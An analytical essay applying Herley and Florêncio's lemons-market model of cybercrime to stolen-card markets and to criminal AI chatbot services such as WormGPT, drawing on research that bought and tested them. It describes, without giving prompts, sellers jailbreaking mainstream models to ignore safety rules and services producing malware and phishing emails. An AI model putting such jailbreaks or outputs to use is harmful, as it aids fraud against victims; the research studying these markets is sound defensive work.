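# Herley and Florêncio's lemons-market view of cybercrime and claims about AI-enabled crime

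## Why stolen-data markets looked like a market for lemons

In the 2000s, criminals traded stolen card numbers, bank logins and fraud tools in public chat rooms, and security companies and newspapers described the trade as a large, well-organised economy. Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009) that these open markets worked badly, because cheats were so common that honest sellers could not get a fair price and had good reason to stay away. In their view, the advertisements in such a market are a poor guide to what anyone there buys or earns.

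Criminals now advertise AI tools in similar markets. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, found them listed on underground marketplaces for uses ranging from writing malicious code to drafting phishing emails. If advertisements in such markets are unreliable, an advert for a powerful criminal chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot works as described, and even weaker evidence of uplift, meaning how much more a criminal can do with AI than with existing tools. Even a working tool may add little. Newcomers on the cybercrime forums covered by *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) complain that AI produces nothing useful without substantial expertise. Herley and Florêncio wrote long before these products existed and did not discuss AI, so applying their argument to it is an inference that needs separate support.

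### The chat-channel markets and their prices

Herley and Florêncio, both of Microsoft Research, presented the paper in June 2009 at the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, held that year at University College London. They studied markets on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text-chat system in which people join a named channel under a nickname they choose. Thomas and Martin (2006), in *The Underground Economy*, counted about 38 active servers hosting such markets, which were easy to find and required no password.

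Franklin, Paxson and colleagues made the most detailed measurements in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (2007). They logged one channel across several IRC networks for seven months of 2006 and collected over 13 million public messages from about 113,000 nicknames. Most of the messages were adverts, many of them repeated by scripts while the seller was away. Offers to sell outnumbered requests to buy by more than two to one. Besides card numbers and bank logins, traders offered hacked computers, mailing lists for spam, and the services of "cashiers", who turn access to an account into money.

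Herley and Florêncio were struck by the prices of stolen data. In November 2008, the security company Symantec had published a report on what it portrayed as a thriving criminal trade. The report was based on a year of watching IRC channels and web forums, according to CIO's *Symantec takes cybercrime snapshot with new report* (2008). Symantec found sellers asking between $0.50 and $12 for a card number, even where the card had several thousand dollars of credit available. A thief who cannot turn a card into cash might well sell it at a discount, but a discount of more than 99% is hard to explain, since somebody else should be willing to cash it out for a smaller cut. The paper's title, *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, refers to this puzzle.

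Another of Herley and Florêncio's examples is weaker. They cite a chat that Thomas and Martin printed, in which a trader asks what 40,000 stolen accounts would sell for, and read the answer as less than $500 in total for accounts with a face value of $10 million. In the log, though, the trader suggests $200 to $300 "an account", is told $250 to $500, and announces plans to retire in a month. That sounds like a price for each account, and 40,000 accounts at $250 each come to exactly $10 million. The puzzle doesn't depend on this example, because the Symantec card prices raise it just as well.

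### Akerlof's model

The paper's answer to the puzzle comes from Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, which explained how a market can fail even when it has willing buyers and sellers. Akerlof's example was used cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. Owners learn over months of driving whether their cars are good, but buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons must sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. That price is too low for owners of good cars but more than a lemon is worth, so owners sell the lemons and keep the good cars, a process known as adverse selection. Average quality falls, and buyers, who expect this, offer even less. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining Akerlof's share of that year's economics prize, rated the article as probably the most important single contribution to its field.

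In Herley and Florêncio's short version of the mathematics, each item has a quality q, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its owner will sell for any price above q, and a buyer who could see the quality would pay up to 3q/2. Every item is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every item could sell if quality were visible.

Now suppose that only the owners know q. At a price p, the only owners who offer their goods are those whose items have a quality below p. The average quality on offer is then p/2. A buyer who expects p/2 will pay at most 3/2 × p/2, or 3p/4, which is less than p, so nobody buys. At a price of 0.80, for example, the average item has a quality of 0.40 and is worth 0.60 to a buyer. Cutting the price to 0.60 does not help, because the better items leave, the average drops to 0.30, and buyers will now pay only 0.45. The same thing happens at every price. (Akerlof's original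 lets quality run from 0 to 2, with the same result.)

This complete collapse depends on the factor of 3/2. If buyers valued each item at more than twice what its owner did, they would pay more than p for goods of average quality p/2, and the whole stock could sell even though buyers couldn't see the quality of each item. This matters for stolen cards, because a thief who can't cash out may put almost no value on a card that is worth hundreds of dollars to someone better equipped. The model shows that hidden quality can make a market collapse, but whether it did so in this market depends partly on how far apart buyers' and sellers' valuations were.

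In the paper's second example, a stolen card number costs the seller $1.00 to obtain, is worth $1.50 on average to the buyer, and sells for $1.25. Sellers offer about 1,000 cards in a channel each day. Someone then offers another 1,000 that are worthless. A buyer who cannot tell them apart now expects $0.75 from a card, which is less than the honest seller paid for it, so trade stops even though both sides would gain from an honest deal. Fewer fakes would be enough, since 500 worthless cards would lower the expected value to $1.00, the seller's cost.

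Franklin and colleagues had proposed deliberately creating what they described as a lemon market. An attacker would enter the market under many false identities, build a good reputation for each, then take buyers' money and deliver nothing, until buyers could no longer tell which sellers were honest. Herley and Florêncio thought the plan was sound but unnecessary, because the traders were already doing this to one another.

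### Five conditions, tested on stolen data

Herley and Florêncio listed five conditions that produce a lemon market and checked the IRC trade against each. The list does not appear in Akerlof's article.

Herley and Florêncio begin with information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does. In these channels, the seller also knew whether he meant to deliver at all. Traders used the word "ripper" for someone who took payment and did not deliver what the deal promised. Herley and Florêncio suspect that buyers' uncertainty about whether a seller was a ripper was far greater than any other uncertainty they faced.

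A buyer of a bank login had to take the seller's word for the balance and could not know whether anyone else had the same login. A login to an account with $2,000 in it is worth up to $2,000 to someone who alone can use it. But the seller can sell the same login many times, leaving each buyer to race an unknown number of rivals to empty the account. A buyer could shut rivals out by changing the password, but most financial institutions then email the account's real owner. Thomas and Martin report that accounts could change hands several times before anybody moved money through them. In the logs that Franklin and colleagues collected, only about 17% of card numbers came from a single source. This suggests that the data circulated freely, though it doesn't measure double selling, because the figure covers cards that people pasted into the open channel and one person could appear as several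 sources.

Software was even harder to judge. A phishing kit is a ready-made copy of a bank's or shop's website, which a fraudster uploads to a server to collect victims' passwords. Cova, Kruegel and Vigna, in *There is No Free Phish*, gathered kits for two months in 2008, ran them on a test machine and recorded every email address to which each kit sent the stolen data. They counted a kit as backdoored if any of those addresses was disguised in the code. Of 353 kits from download sites, 129 had such a backdoor, as did 61 of the 150 kits they recovered from live phishing sites. Twenty of those 61 sent data to addresses that also appeared in kits from the download sites, so the people running them had apparently not noticed the backdoors. Because the download sites gave their kits away, these findings are better evidence about free bait than about goods for sale. However, Virus Bulletin's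 *Phishers phishing phishers' phishes* (2008) reported research that had found the same trick in kits that criminals had bought.

Herley and Florêncio say only that the incentive to pass off bad goods as good ones needs no demonstration. Inventing a card number costs nothing, and the usual means of payment, an online currency called e-gold, was anonymous and irreversible. Channel administrators seem to have been tempted to cheat too. Many channels had a bot that supposedly looked up a card's credit limit. Franklin and colleagues read the source code of one and found that it worked out a fixed reply from the card number without looking anything up. They suspected that administrators were using the credit-limit command to harvest cards. Over the seven months, traders entered 25,696 different card numbers into it, about a quarter of all the distinct numbers in the logs, and its use was generally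 rising.

A market for lemons also requires that honest sellers have no credible way to prove their goods are real. Thomas and Martin mention one trader who posted a screenshot of a Wells Fargo account with $21,431.18 in it. Herley and Florêncio point out that the balance in a screenshot is easy to alter. Even a genuine screenshot would not show whether the seller would hand over the login after payment, or how many other people had it. Sellers of services had a similar problem, since a cashier could not prove in advance that he would pass on the proceeds. Free samples were more persuasive, because a buyer could test a sample card by charging a $1 donation to it. But a working sample showed only that the seller once had one good card, and Franklin and colleagues noted that anyone could copy card numbers from one channel and present them as samples in another.

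The fourth condition is that the quality of sellers varies continuously or is low on average. Herley and Florêncio's main figure for this is too high. They say that 22% of the card numbers posted each day failed the Luhn check, a simple calculation on a card's digits that catches typing errors. In the study they cite, an average of 402 numbers a day passed and 88 failed, which is a failure rate of 18%. The 22% comes from dividing the failures by the passes rather than by the total. Over the whole period, with duplicates removed, 13,347 of 100,490 numbers failed, or 13%.

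These percentages are weak evidence about cheating. Franklin and colleagues attribute the failures to novices, because free programs could generate numbers that pass the check, and a competent ripper would have used one. The true share of worthless cards could therefore have been far higher than 22%. There is better evidence of bad faith in the adverts, many of which end with a curse on rippers, and in the channels that administrators kept for naming them.

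Herley and Florêncio argue that those channels met the last condition, a lack of effective quality assurance. Legal markets have warranties, refunds and courts. Akerlof adds brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by shopping elsewhere. A cheated buyer on IRC could not claim a refund or sue. The markets did have a rough reputation system, in which administrators approved nicknames that had supplied good samples and banned those of known cheats. Herley and Florêncio consider this far too weak. They quote Symantec's remark that an accused ripper "can simply switch nicknames", and they note that rippers could profit by slandering honest rivals. A seller who dealt fairly gained a good reputation only with that buyer, because the rest of the market never heard about the sale.

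The logs fit this picture but don't quite prove it. An average of 553 new nicknames appeared each day, and most nicknames were active for less than 40 minutes, but nobody counted how many of the new names belonged to banned sellers coming back. About one in twenty nicknames lasted for more than 112 days, which Franklin and colleagues took as a sign that some traders were building relationships. Many participants also refused to deal with anyone unverified, or made the unverified party deliver first. Thomas and Martin go further and describe the traders as largely self-policing, with meticulous records of who had cheated them. The paper's case is most open to dispute on this condition, which depends on how well a crude system worked.

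Herley and Florêncio reply that if every seller in such a market were honest, the first one willing to cheat could profit indefinitely. They conclude that stolen data meets the five conditions more fully than used cars do, because a buyer can at least inspect a car. This is a good argument against the idea that the channels were mostly honest, but it leaves open how many cheats a market can withstand before honest traders give up or find somewhere better to trade.

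### Advertisements without sales

Settling that would take records of actual deals, but Herley and Florêncio found no confirmed sale of illicit goods in the main studies of these markets. They attributed this to legal, ethical and practical obstacles, since a researcher can hardly buy stolen cards to see whether they arrive. The closest thing to a confirmed sale in Thomas and Martin is a Western Union notice for a $900 transfer, marked as picked up, which a cashier had pasted into the channel as an advertisement and which is about as easy to fake as the screenshot.

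The method was also bound to miss sales. Franklin and colleagues logged only public messages, and they say that private messages held most of the details of transactions. Thomas and Martin likewise describe private conversation as the normal way to finalise a deal. It is also unclear how typical the logged channels were. *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* (2007), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, pointed out that Franklin and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. The public log of a channel would have looked much the same whether hardly anybody bought anything or buyers met good sellers there and then dealt with them privately.

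## The cost of cheating, and markets that reduced it

### The ripper tax

Herley and Florêncio thought that some trade continued in the chat channels, but that rippers took a cut of it. If a share q of all trades are with rippers, that share of buyers' money leaves the market and buyers get nothing for it, much like a tax on every sale. They called this the ripper tax.

They could not measure q, because no study had recorded a completed deal, so they worked backwards from prices. Let p be the price of a stolen card number, V the amount a buyer can expect to steal with a genuine one, and m the profit he demands, as a fraction of the money he puts at risk. Only a share 1 − q of the cards are genuine, so each card he buys brings in V(1 − q) on average. The most he will pay is the price at which this just covers his outlay and his profit:

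V(1 − q) = p(1 + m)

Herley and Florêncio set the price of a card at $3.50, a round figure from within Symantec's range. To estimate V, the amount a buyer can steal with a working card, they started with $350, the median loss in a Federal Trade Commission survey of fraud victims. They assumed that banks prevent 90% of fraud, which reduces V to $35, and that buyers want to double their money, which makes m, the return they require, 100%. Then 35(1 − q) = 7, so q, the share of cards sold by rippers, is 0.8. Out of every 1,000 cards sold, 800 come from rippers and 200 work. Buyers pay $3,500 and steal $7,000, for a profit of $3,500. Rippers collect $2,800 of what buyers pay, and honest sellers collect the other $700.

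Honest sellers bear most of the cost of cheating. On the same figures, buyers would pay up to $17.50 a card in a market without rippers, five times as much as they would with rippers.

The 80% figure, though, depends heavily on the assumed fraud-prevention rate and card price. Herley and Florêncio offered the 90% prevention rate as an example, not a measurement, and did not try other values. If banks stop 95% of fraud, V is $17.50 and q falls to 60%. If they stop 98%, V is $7, which is just enough for a buyer to double his $3.50, and q is zero. The price matters just as much. With V at $35, Symantec's lowest card price, $0.50, implies that 97% of sales are with rippers, and its highest, $12, implies 31%. A low price could therefore mean that most sellers are cheats or that stolen cards are hard to use, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

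Herley and Florêncio also argue for a high rate of cheating without relying on prices. A government that wants revenue keeps taxes low enough for trade to continue, but rippers act independently, and one who holds back only leaves more for the others. Together they should therefore push q up until the market barely survives. This argument gives a reason to expect heavy cheating but no figure for it, and it assumes that nothing keeps new rippers out.

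A taxed market also differs from Akerlof's example, in which nobody trades at any price. Suppose that a card costs an honest seller $1 to obtain, as in the paper's other example, and that V and m are as above. Honest sellers could then cover their costs until rippers made up about 94% of the market. (This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the same equation.)

Herley and Florêncio give four reasons people would keep trading in such a market. Some want partners and have nowhere else to meet them. Newcomers may not know better. Others have stolen something they can't use, so any price is better than none. The rest are rippers, who are there to cheat the other traders.

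### Two tiers

Anyone who can avoid the tax has good reason to. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has costs, and when those costs are high or uncertain, people do better to keep working with the same partners. Herley and Florêncio applied this to crime. A buyer who has found an honest seller does better to go back to him than to risk dealing with strangers. With the figures above, the two could settle on $10 a card. The seller would get almost three times the market price, and the buyer would make a profit of $25 on each card instead of an average of $3.50.

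They argued that this creates an underground economy with two tiers. Organised groups in the upper tier deal with trusted partners and probably take most of the profit. Everybody in the lower tier has to trade with strangers in open markets. Moving up is hard because an established group has no reason to share its profits with someone whose skills or goods are easy to find elsewhere.

They had some evidence for this. Thomas and Martin had noticed that people selling services in the channels wanted long-term customers. Researchers attributed about half of all phishing attacks to a single gang, Rockphish. The controllers of the Storm botnet, a large network of hijacked computers, appeared to be sending spam for themselves rather than renting out the service. But a gang might also dominate because it is better at the work, so none of this shows that cheating drove criminals into groups.

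An experiment can separate the two explanations. *How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 2009 paper, reports one in which 392 people traded for 20 rounds in small online markets, each with three sellers and four buyers. Sellers in every market could lie about what they had produced. In some markets, each purchase also had a 20% chance of never arriving, and buyers did not know that the seller wasn't to blame. Over the last ten rounds, these markets achieved 70% less of the possible gains from trade than the undisturbed ones, but sold only 18% fewer goods. Sellers earned 63% less, while buyers' earnings did not change, which is roughly the split the ripper tax should produce.

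The disrupted markets also became more concentrated. The largest seller ended up with 59% of sales, against 41% in the undisturbed markets. This was partly because a seller with two sales in a round had only a 4% chance of failing on both, while a seller with one sale had a 20% chance of failing his only customer. In all the markets, buyers were more likely to buy when the seller they had last dealt with had something to offer. Gallo and colleagues also replaced a fifth of all ratings with random ones, which did not reduce the gains from trade, perhaps because buyers relied on their own experience. The participants weren't criminals, and a 20% failure rate is far below 80%, but the experiment shows that unreliable delivery can shift trade towards a dominant seller without stopping it.

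### Reputation, vetting and trials

Besides forming private partnerships to avoid being cheated, criminals built open or semi-open markets with rules against cheating. These markets are the main objection to applying the 2009 argument to later periods. Much of the trade moved from chat channels to web forums, where people have to register and their past posts stay visible.

Allodi, Corradin and Massacci compared two forums in *Then and Now* and found that a forum alone is not enough to curb cheating. The one they call a failure, Carders.de, was a mainly German-language market for stolen cards. Hackers leaked its database in 2010, which gave the researchers a year of posts and private messages. Of 2,908 traders, the administrators had banned 205 as rippers. Members could award each other reputation points, but banned users had higher scores on average than everyone else. The rules required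 five posts to enter the main market and 150 to enter the elite section, but more than half of the users in each had got in with fewer. Rippers received as many private messages opening a trade as normal users did, which suggests that buyers could not tell them apart.

Even so, people did business there. Of the 50 randomly chosen private conversations the researchers read, 43 were about a trade and 27 ended in an agreement. Herley and Florêncio lacked these records, which fit a heavily taxed market better than a collapsed one. The records don't show how many of the 27 sellers delivered.

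The successful market was a Russian-language forum for malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). The researchers call it HackMarket.ru to hide its identity. They joined in 2011 and watched it for about three years. Applicants had to prove that they owned accounts on other criminal forums. Only members with more than 30 posts could change anyone's reputation, and by at most five points a day. A buyer who felt cheated could bring a case, with chat logs and payment records as evidence, and the accused had seven days to reply.

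Allodi and colleagues describe three of these trials. In the first, over $390, the accused seller never replied, and the administrators banned him after a week. The second, over $2,800, took 29 days and also ended in a ban. In the third, over $1,400, the seller showed that he had never collected the payment, and the administrators cleared him. Sellers bothered to defend themselves, which suggests that an account on this forum was worth keeping, unlike a nickname on IRC.

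These rules weaken several of the five conditions for a lemon market. Checks on applicants raise the average quality of sellers. A reputation that is hard to fake lets honest sellers set themselves apart credibly, and trials provide some of the quality assurance that the chat channels lacked. Cheating is also less profitable because a banned trader cannot easily return. The information asymmetry remains, since a buyer still can't inspect malware properly before paying for it.

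The comparison is limited because the two forums differed in language and goods as well as in rules, and because the researchers had no count of HackMarket.ru's rippers, since they could not download its records without giving themselves away. Much of their evidence that its products worked is also indirect and comes from security companies' reports of attacks that used tools sold there.

Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, looked for a more objective sign of a forum's success. They searched 23 forums for 836 aliases used by 480 criminals indicted between 2011 and 2021. They counted a forum as successful if at least one of these people had advertised there the kind of goods or services that led to the charges. They found 32 such matches across nine forums.

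They then checked each forum for 28 features, including escrow, entry fees and bans for scammers. The successful forums resembled one another more than the rest did, and they were more likely to screen members or sellers. Having neutral mediators, meaning administrators who did not trade on the forum themselves, was the only single feature that clearly separated the two groups. This is plausible, since sellers have reason to avoid a market where a competitor settles disputes. But with so many features and only 23 forums, the result could be chance, and Campobasso and colleagues treat their statistical tests as a guide to discussion rather than as proof. They also recorded the rules in 2022 and 2023, often years after the crimes, and found that several forums had deleted material or hidden some members' profiles.

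Good rules may not have been typical of criminal markets. *All Your Cards Are Belong To Us* (2016) compared five forums for stolen cards and found only one with a working reputation system about as elaborate as eBay's. Another forum had the same system, but it was switched off.

The best records of trading come from Hack Forums, a large and long-running forum with a history of scams. In June 2018 its administrators introduced a system for logging deals as contracts, and made it compulsory from March 2019. In *Turning Up the Dial*, Vu, Hughes and colleagues analysed all 188,236 contracts up to June 2020. The forum offered no formal escrow, but each side could rate the other once a deal was complete, or open a dispute, which made the deal's details visible to members who had paid for an upgraded account.

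Traders completed 43.5% of the contracts and disputed about 1%. If we count only contracts that ended in completion or dispute, the disputed share is 2.5%, far below an 80% ripper tax. The true rate of cheating could be well above 2.5%, because some victims won't complain, others may never find out they were cheated, and another 40% of contracts were accepted but never completed, for reasons not recorded in the data.

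Most of the contracts whose contents were public swapped one form of money for another, such as Bitcoin for PayPal credit, and in these trades people soon know whether the money has arrived. Newcomers often began with small exchanges of this kind to build a record. Some sellers also gave products away in return for good reviews, so a good rating did not always mean that someone had paid and been satisfied. As in the laboratory markets, trade was concentrated, with about 5% of users taking part in more than 70% of contracts.

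### Escrow and what it cannot check

Escrow deals with rippers more directly, because a third party holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive and a seller who sends nothing isn't paid. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) describes how the Russian-language forum exploit.in uses escrow in the trade in crypters, tools that disguise malware from antivirus software. The forum expects traders to use a "guarantor", who holds the money and settles disputes. Moderators close the threads of sellers who break the rules, and reopen them only after the seller pays a deposit of $500 to $1,500. Not everyone complies, and one buyer complained publicly that a seller had ignored the escrow service.

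In terms of the five conditions, escrow removes much of the incentive to cheat and provides some quality assurance, but the buyer still doesn't know what he is getting. Defects may appear only after the seller has been paid. A crypter might work on the day of delivery and fail a week later, and a card number might work once and then turn out to have been sold to ten other people.

Escrow also requires buyers and sellers to trust the agent who holds the money. Campobasso and colleagues describe a case in which someone offered stolen government spyware on a forum for an eight-figure sum. An established member objected that "even the most honest escrow would be tempted" with $50 million in his wallet.

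Administrators of dark-web markets have given in to that temptation. These markets are websites, hidden by anonymising software, that sell mostly drugs and offer ratings, escrow and often mediation. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), most of the 88 markets that operated between 2011 and 2015 were very small and soon disappeared, and sellers could opt out of escrow and ask for payment in advance. Evolution, one of the largest, ended in an exit scam, meaning its operators shut the site and kept the money they were holding for customers.

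If escrow and ratings had solved the problem of trust, we might expect criminals to buy most of what they need on these markets. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Plug and Prey?*, using data from 2011 to 2017 on eight markets, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They listed the components a profit-making cybercriminal might want to buy, such as malware, hosting and ways of cashing out. They then sorted about 44,000 listings with a text classifier and used buyers' reviews as a minimum count of sales.

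Van Wegberg and colleagues found that criminals could outsource only part of their operations. Goods and services for other criminals brought in at least $8 million over the whole period, and $7.9 million of that came from the cash-out category, which included stolen card details. The other nine categories brought in about $610,000 in total, including less than $58,000 from malware. They found no offers for three components, including customer support for victims of extortion. Sales grew, but they concluded that criminals still could not buy some critical parts of their operations.

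Distrust is only one possible reason for this. Van Wegberg and colleagues start from a theory descended from Coase's, in which anonymous markets suit standard products that any seller could supply, while custom work calls for a closer relationship. A criminal who needs malware built for a particular bank would have to work with its developer even if everybody were honest. Some trade may also have gone through forums and other channels that the study did not cover.

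There were also signs of poor quality. The best-selling group of listings in the cash-out category was for computer-generated card numbers that no bank has issued. Some buyers may have known this and wanted the numbers for websites that run only a simple check like Luhn's. Buyers who expected real cards got lemons, even though the market had ratings and escrow.

More recently, criminals have moved some of their trade to the messaging app Telegram. In *Where is Dmitry going?*, Allodi, Ricaldi and colleagues (2024) looked for trust mechanisms in 543 mainly Russian-language criminal groups and channels there. They found only a few of the mechanisms that forums use, and traders rarely mentioned them. They suggested that someone who found channels by following links from one to another would see little beyond low-value trade, such as stolen data. Channels that sellers linked to in their forum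 adverts looked more useful, since they could draw on trust established on the forum.

Huione Guarantee is evidence that large open markets can work among criminals. It was a Chinese-language marketplace on Telegram, part of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group, and acted as the escrow agent between merchants and their customers, many of whom wanted to launder the proceeds of online scams. In May 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network found that Huione Group had laundered at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean cyber thefts. That figure covers the whole group, which also ran payment and cryptocurrency businesses, so it does not measure sales on the marketplace. Telegram shut down the marketplace's channels the same month.

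A business of that kind was clearly not at the bottom of the underground economy. It does not fit the two-tier picture very well either, because strangers could trade there without first joining a gang. But laundering suits escrow unusually well, because the customer can see whether the money has arrived and the agent can hold a payment until it does. When software is delivered, neither the customer nor the agent can be sure that it does what the seller promised.

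## AI tools sold to criminals

Criminals who pay for AI mostly rent access to a chatbot that a seller runs on a website or on Telegram. The seller promises that it will answer requests that mainstream models refuse, and charges by the month or by the message. A customer can try the service and stop paying if it disappoints, which isn't possible with a batch of stolen card numbers. The lemons argument therefore applies only partly to these services.

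WormGPT is the best-known of these criminal AI services. According to Thrive's *The AI Copycat Economy*, by an analyst who tracks underground markets, it appeared on Hack Forums in June 2023. It was a version of GPT-J, an openly available model, further trained on malware and phishing material. Its creator shut it down within months, after media exposure. Big Think reports that it is unclear how much damage, if any, its users did. A rival, FraudGPT, appeared a month after WormGPT, and other sellers soon took over the WormGPT name.

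### What researchers got for their money

For *Malla*, Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University searched nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 criminal AI services on sale by October 2023. They added 198 chatbots set up for similar purposes on two ordinary hosting sites, for a total of 212. They identified eight language models behind these services, all made by AI companies or open-source developers. Some sellers had jailbroken a mainstream model by finding wording that made it ignore its safety rules. Others had put a new front end on a model with few such rules.

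Lin and colleagues asked sellers for a free copy before paying. They got two services that way and bought seven more. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing. When the researchers asked how well DarkBERT worked, its seller became suspicious and refused to deal with them.

These purchases come close to measuring q, the share of trades made with rippers, directly. Three of the ten paid orders (30%) failed, compared with 80% in Herley and Florêncio's example for stolen cards. Ten orders are too few to establish the rate, and one order per service doesn't show how many customers each service had. The three failures included the two most famous brands and the most expensive service, at $199 a month, so buyers who chose by fame or price may well have done worse.

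WormGPT's operators received money, though probably less than was reported. Lin and colleagues followed 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023 and put the total at $28,325. This seems to be a mistake, because they value 0.241 bitcoin at $26,783 and 2.41 ether at $1,542, roughly the October 2023 prices of one whole bitcoin and one whole ether. Multiplying the amounts received by those prices gives about $10,200, or $121 a payment, which is close to the advertised price of €109 a month. Either total shows only that people paid for WormGPT. Lin and colleagues also paid and got nothing, and several forum users complained of the same thing.

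The nine services that arrived varied widely in quality. When asked for malicious code, EscapeGPT produced code that compiled (a basic check that a program can run) 67% of the time, and XXXGPT only 5%. Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly at writing code, phishing emails and phishing websites, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did much better at code and phishing emails. We would expect this in a market where buyers can't tell good services from bad ones, but the market was only a few months old and prices may not have had time to settle.

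Some of the output was usable. Two security professionals examined 30 of the programs that had compiled and escaped detection by security tools, and judged 26 to be malicious. Lin and colleagues also set a harder task, asking for programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software, and none of the 50 they received worked. They then showed phishing emails to 83 people, who recognised as phishing 78% of those written by the chatbots and 69% of older ones written without AI. The underlying models all date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of how a service that resells a current model would perform.

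### How well the lemons argument fits

No author appears to have applied Herley and Florêncio's paper to criminal AI services by name, but three of its five conditions for a lemons market clearly hold. Cheating pays, because cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse and a chatbot website costs little to set up. Quality varies widely, as Lin and colleagues' tests show. Quality assurance is patchy. Lin and colleagues found no scam reports on the sellers' own listing pages, even for WormGPT and FraudGPT, which customers were reporting as scams elsewhere.

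The remaining conditions, information asymmetry and the lack of a credible way to prove quality, are weaker for AI tools than they were for stolen cards. A customer can start with a small purchase. DarkGPT, for example, charged $0.78 for 50 messages. He can also send the same request to a mainstream model and compare the answers. If he subscribes and is disappointed, he loses a month's fee.

The seller also doesn't need exclusive access to the chatbot because, unlike a stolen bank login, it can serve a second customer without becoming less useful to the first. Honest chatbot businesses make their money by selling the same thing many times. A subscriber who stays for six months also pays six times as much as one who leaves after the first month, which gives the seller some reason to provide what he promised, provided that he expects to be in business that long.

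Trials mainly help people who can judge the answers. An experienced programmer will soon notice that code is useless, but a beginner may not, and sellers often aim their adverts at beginners. One advert from early 2023, reproduced in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, promised to give "anyone access to malicious activity" from home. The same service could therefore be a lemon for novices even if skilled customers can judge it like any ordinary product.

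In three respects, the lemons problem is as strong for AI tools as it was for stolen cards. The simplest is fake access. A seller who never intends to deliver has no tool for the buyer to test, and the buyer finds this out only after paying.

Hidden logging may be worse, because the buyer may never find out that the seller is keeping his requests, which can reveal whom he plans to attack and how. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) describes forum users who worry that criminal AI services might be police traps or contain backdoors. One user pointed out that the seller of an automated phone-scam tool could have the victims' passwords sent to himself while the customer did the work. Cova and colleagues found the same trick in phishing kits in 2008.

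Claims of special training are also hard to check. Even Lin and colleagues had to train a classifier on about 15,000 sample answers from six candidate models to find out which models three of the services used. The underlying model affects what a service is worth and how long it will last, though a customer who is happy with the answers might not care where they come from. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, WolfGPT (for which customers had paid $150), Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working.

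Brand names protect buyers of criminal AI tools less than they protect buyers in Akerlof's legal markets. Nobody controls the WormGPT name, so a seller can use it to cheat customers and leave the next seller with a damaged reputation. The security company Rapid7, in *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), describes the current versions as unrelated to the original and often just front ends for commercial models such as Grok. CSO Online (2026) reports that some sellers using the name take payment and provide nothing.

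### What forum users say

The largest study of how criminals have adopted AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They searched the centre's archive of underground forums for words connected with AI and found 97,895 discussion threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They read about 3,200 of them closely. They sampled about 600 of these at random and used a language model to pick out the rest as relevant to coding with AI. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's selection alone would have been misleading, because it made AI coding look far more common than it was. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads.

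Until late 2024, developers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and enjoyed seeing a chatbot discuss forbidden subjects. They said very little about whether the tools were useful. Many reviews were unfavourable, and people reported that the tools failed to produce usable code without a lot of expert help. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices learned from these services or used them to build working tools.

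In a 2024 post, people who appeared to be the developers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot described it as just an unrestricted ChatGPT. They said it ran on GPT-J and that anyone could get results at least as good by jailbreaking ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues withhold the product's name, though WormGPT also ran on GPT-J. The posters were complaining about press coverage and had a motive to play the product down, but their description fits what Lin and colleagues found in other services.

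Talk of criminal chatbots declined from early 2024, and users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. We would expect this from the lemons argument, but a simpler explanation is competition from mainstream models, which are usually better and often free. Even an honest seller whose customers could inspect everything would find it hard to charge much for an old open model. The forum posts don't show how much of the decline came from distrust and how much from competition.

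From January 2026, forum members used Claude, Anthropic's mainstream model, for coding on a large scale, much as legitimate programmers did. They used it mostly for the ordinary programming that a criminal business needs, and it worked well mainly for people who already had the skills. Many announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

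The study's main limit is that it covers only forums that anyone can join, not invitation-only groups or private conversations, and people who have found a profitable use for AI have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if criminals had made a real advance, somebody would normally be selling tools or services based on it in the forums. Up to December 2025, they found no serious malware on sale with a built-in language model, only fairly trivial products whose sellers said that AI had helped to write them. Their reply is reasonable for anything that people want to sell widely, but less convincing for a gang that keeps a good tool to itself, as Herley and Florêncio's upper tier would.

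Dupont and colleagues read 163 threads, dating from January to July 2025, from 21 forums, including some that vet new members or admit them by invitation. A threat-intelligence company where one of them works supplied the data and the AI search tool they used to find the threads. Some of the posters may have been security analysts posing as criminals, and skilled criminals may have held back what they knew even in the restricted forums.

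Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products, only six of which were mentioned more than twice. WormGPT was mentioned most often, 13 times, although its original version had closed two years earlier. In several threads, people were trying to find out whether a product existed at all. Dupont and colleagues concluded that a significant share of these tools were of low value or outright scams, but they did not say how large. They had already excluded discussions of AI for automated cryptocurrency investment because these looked like attempts to swindle gullible criminals.

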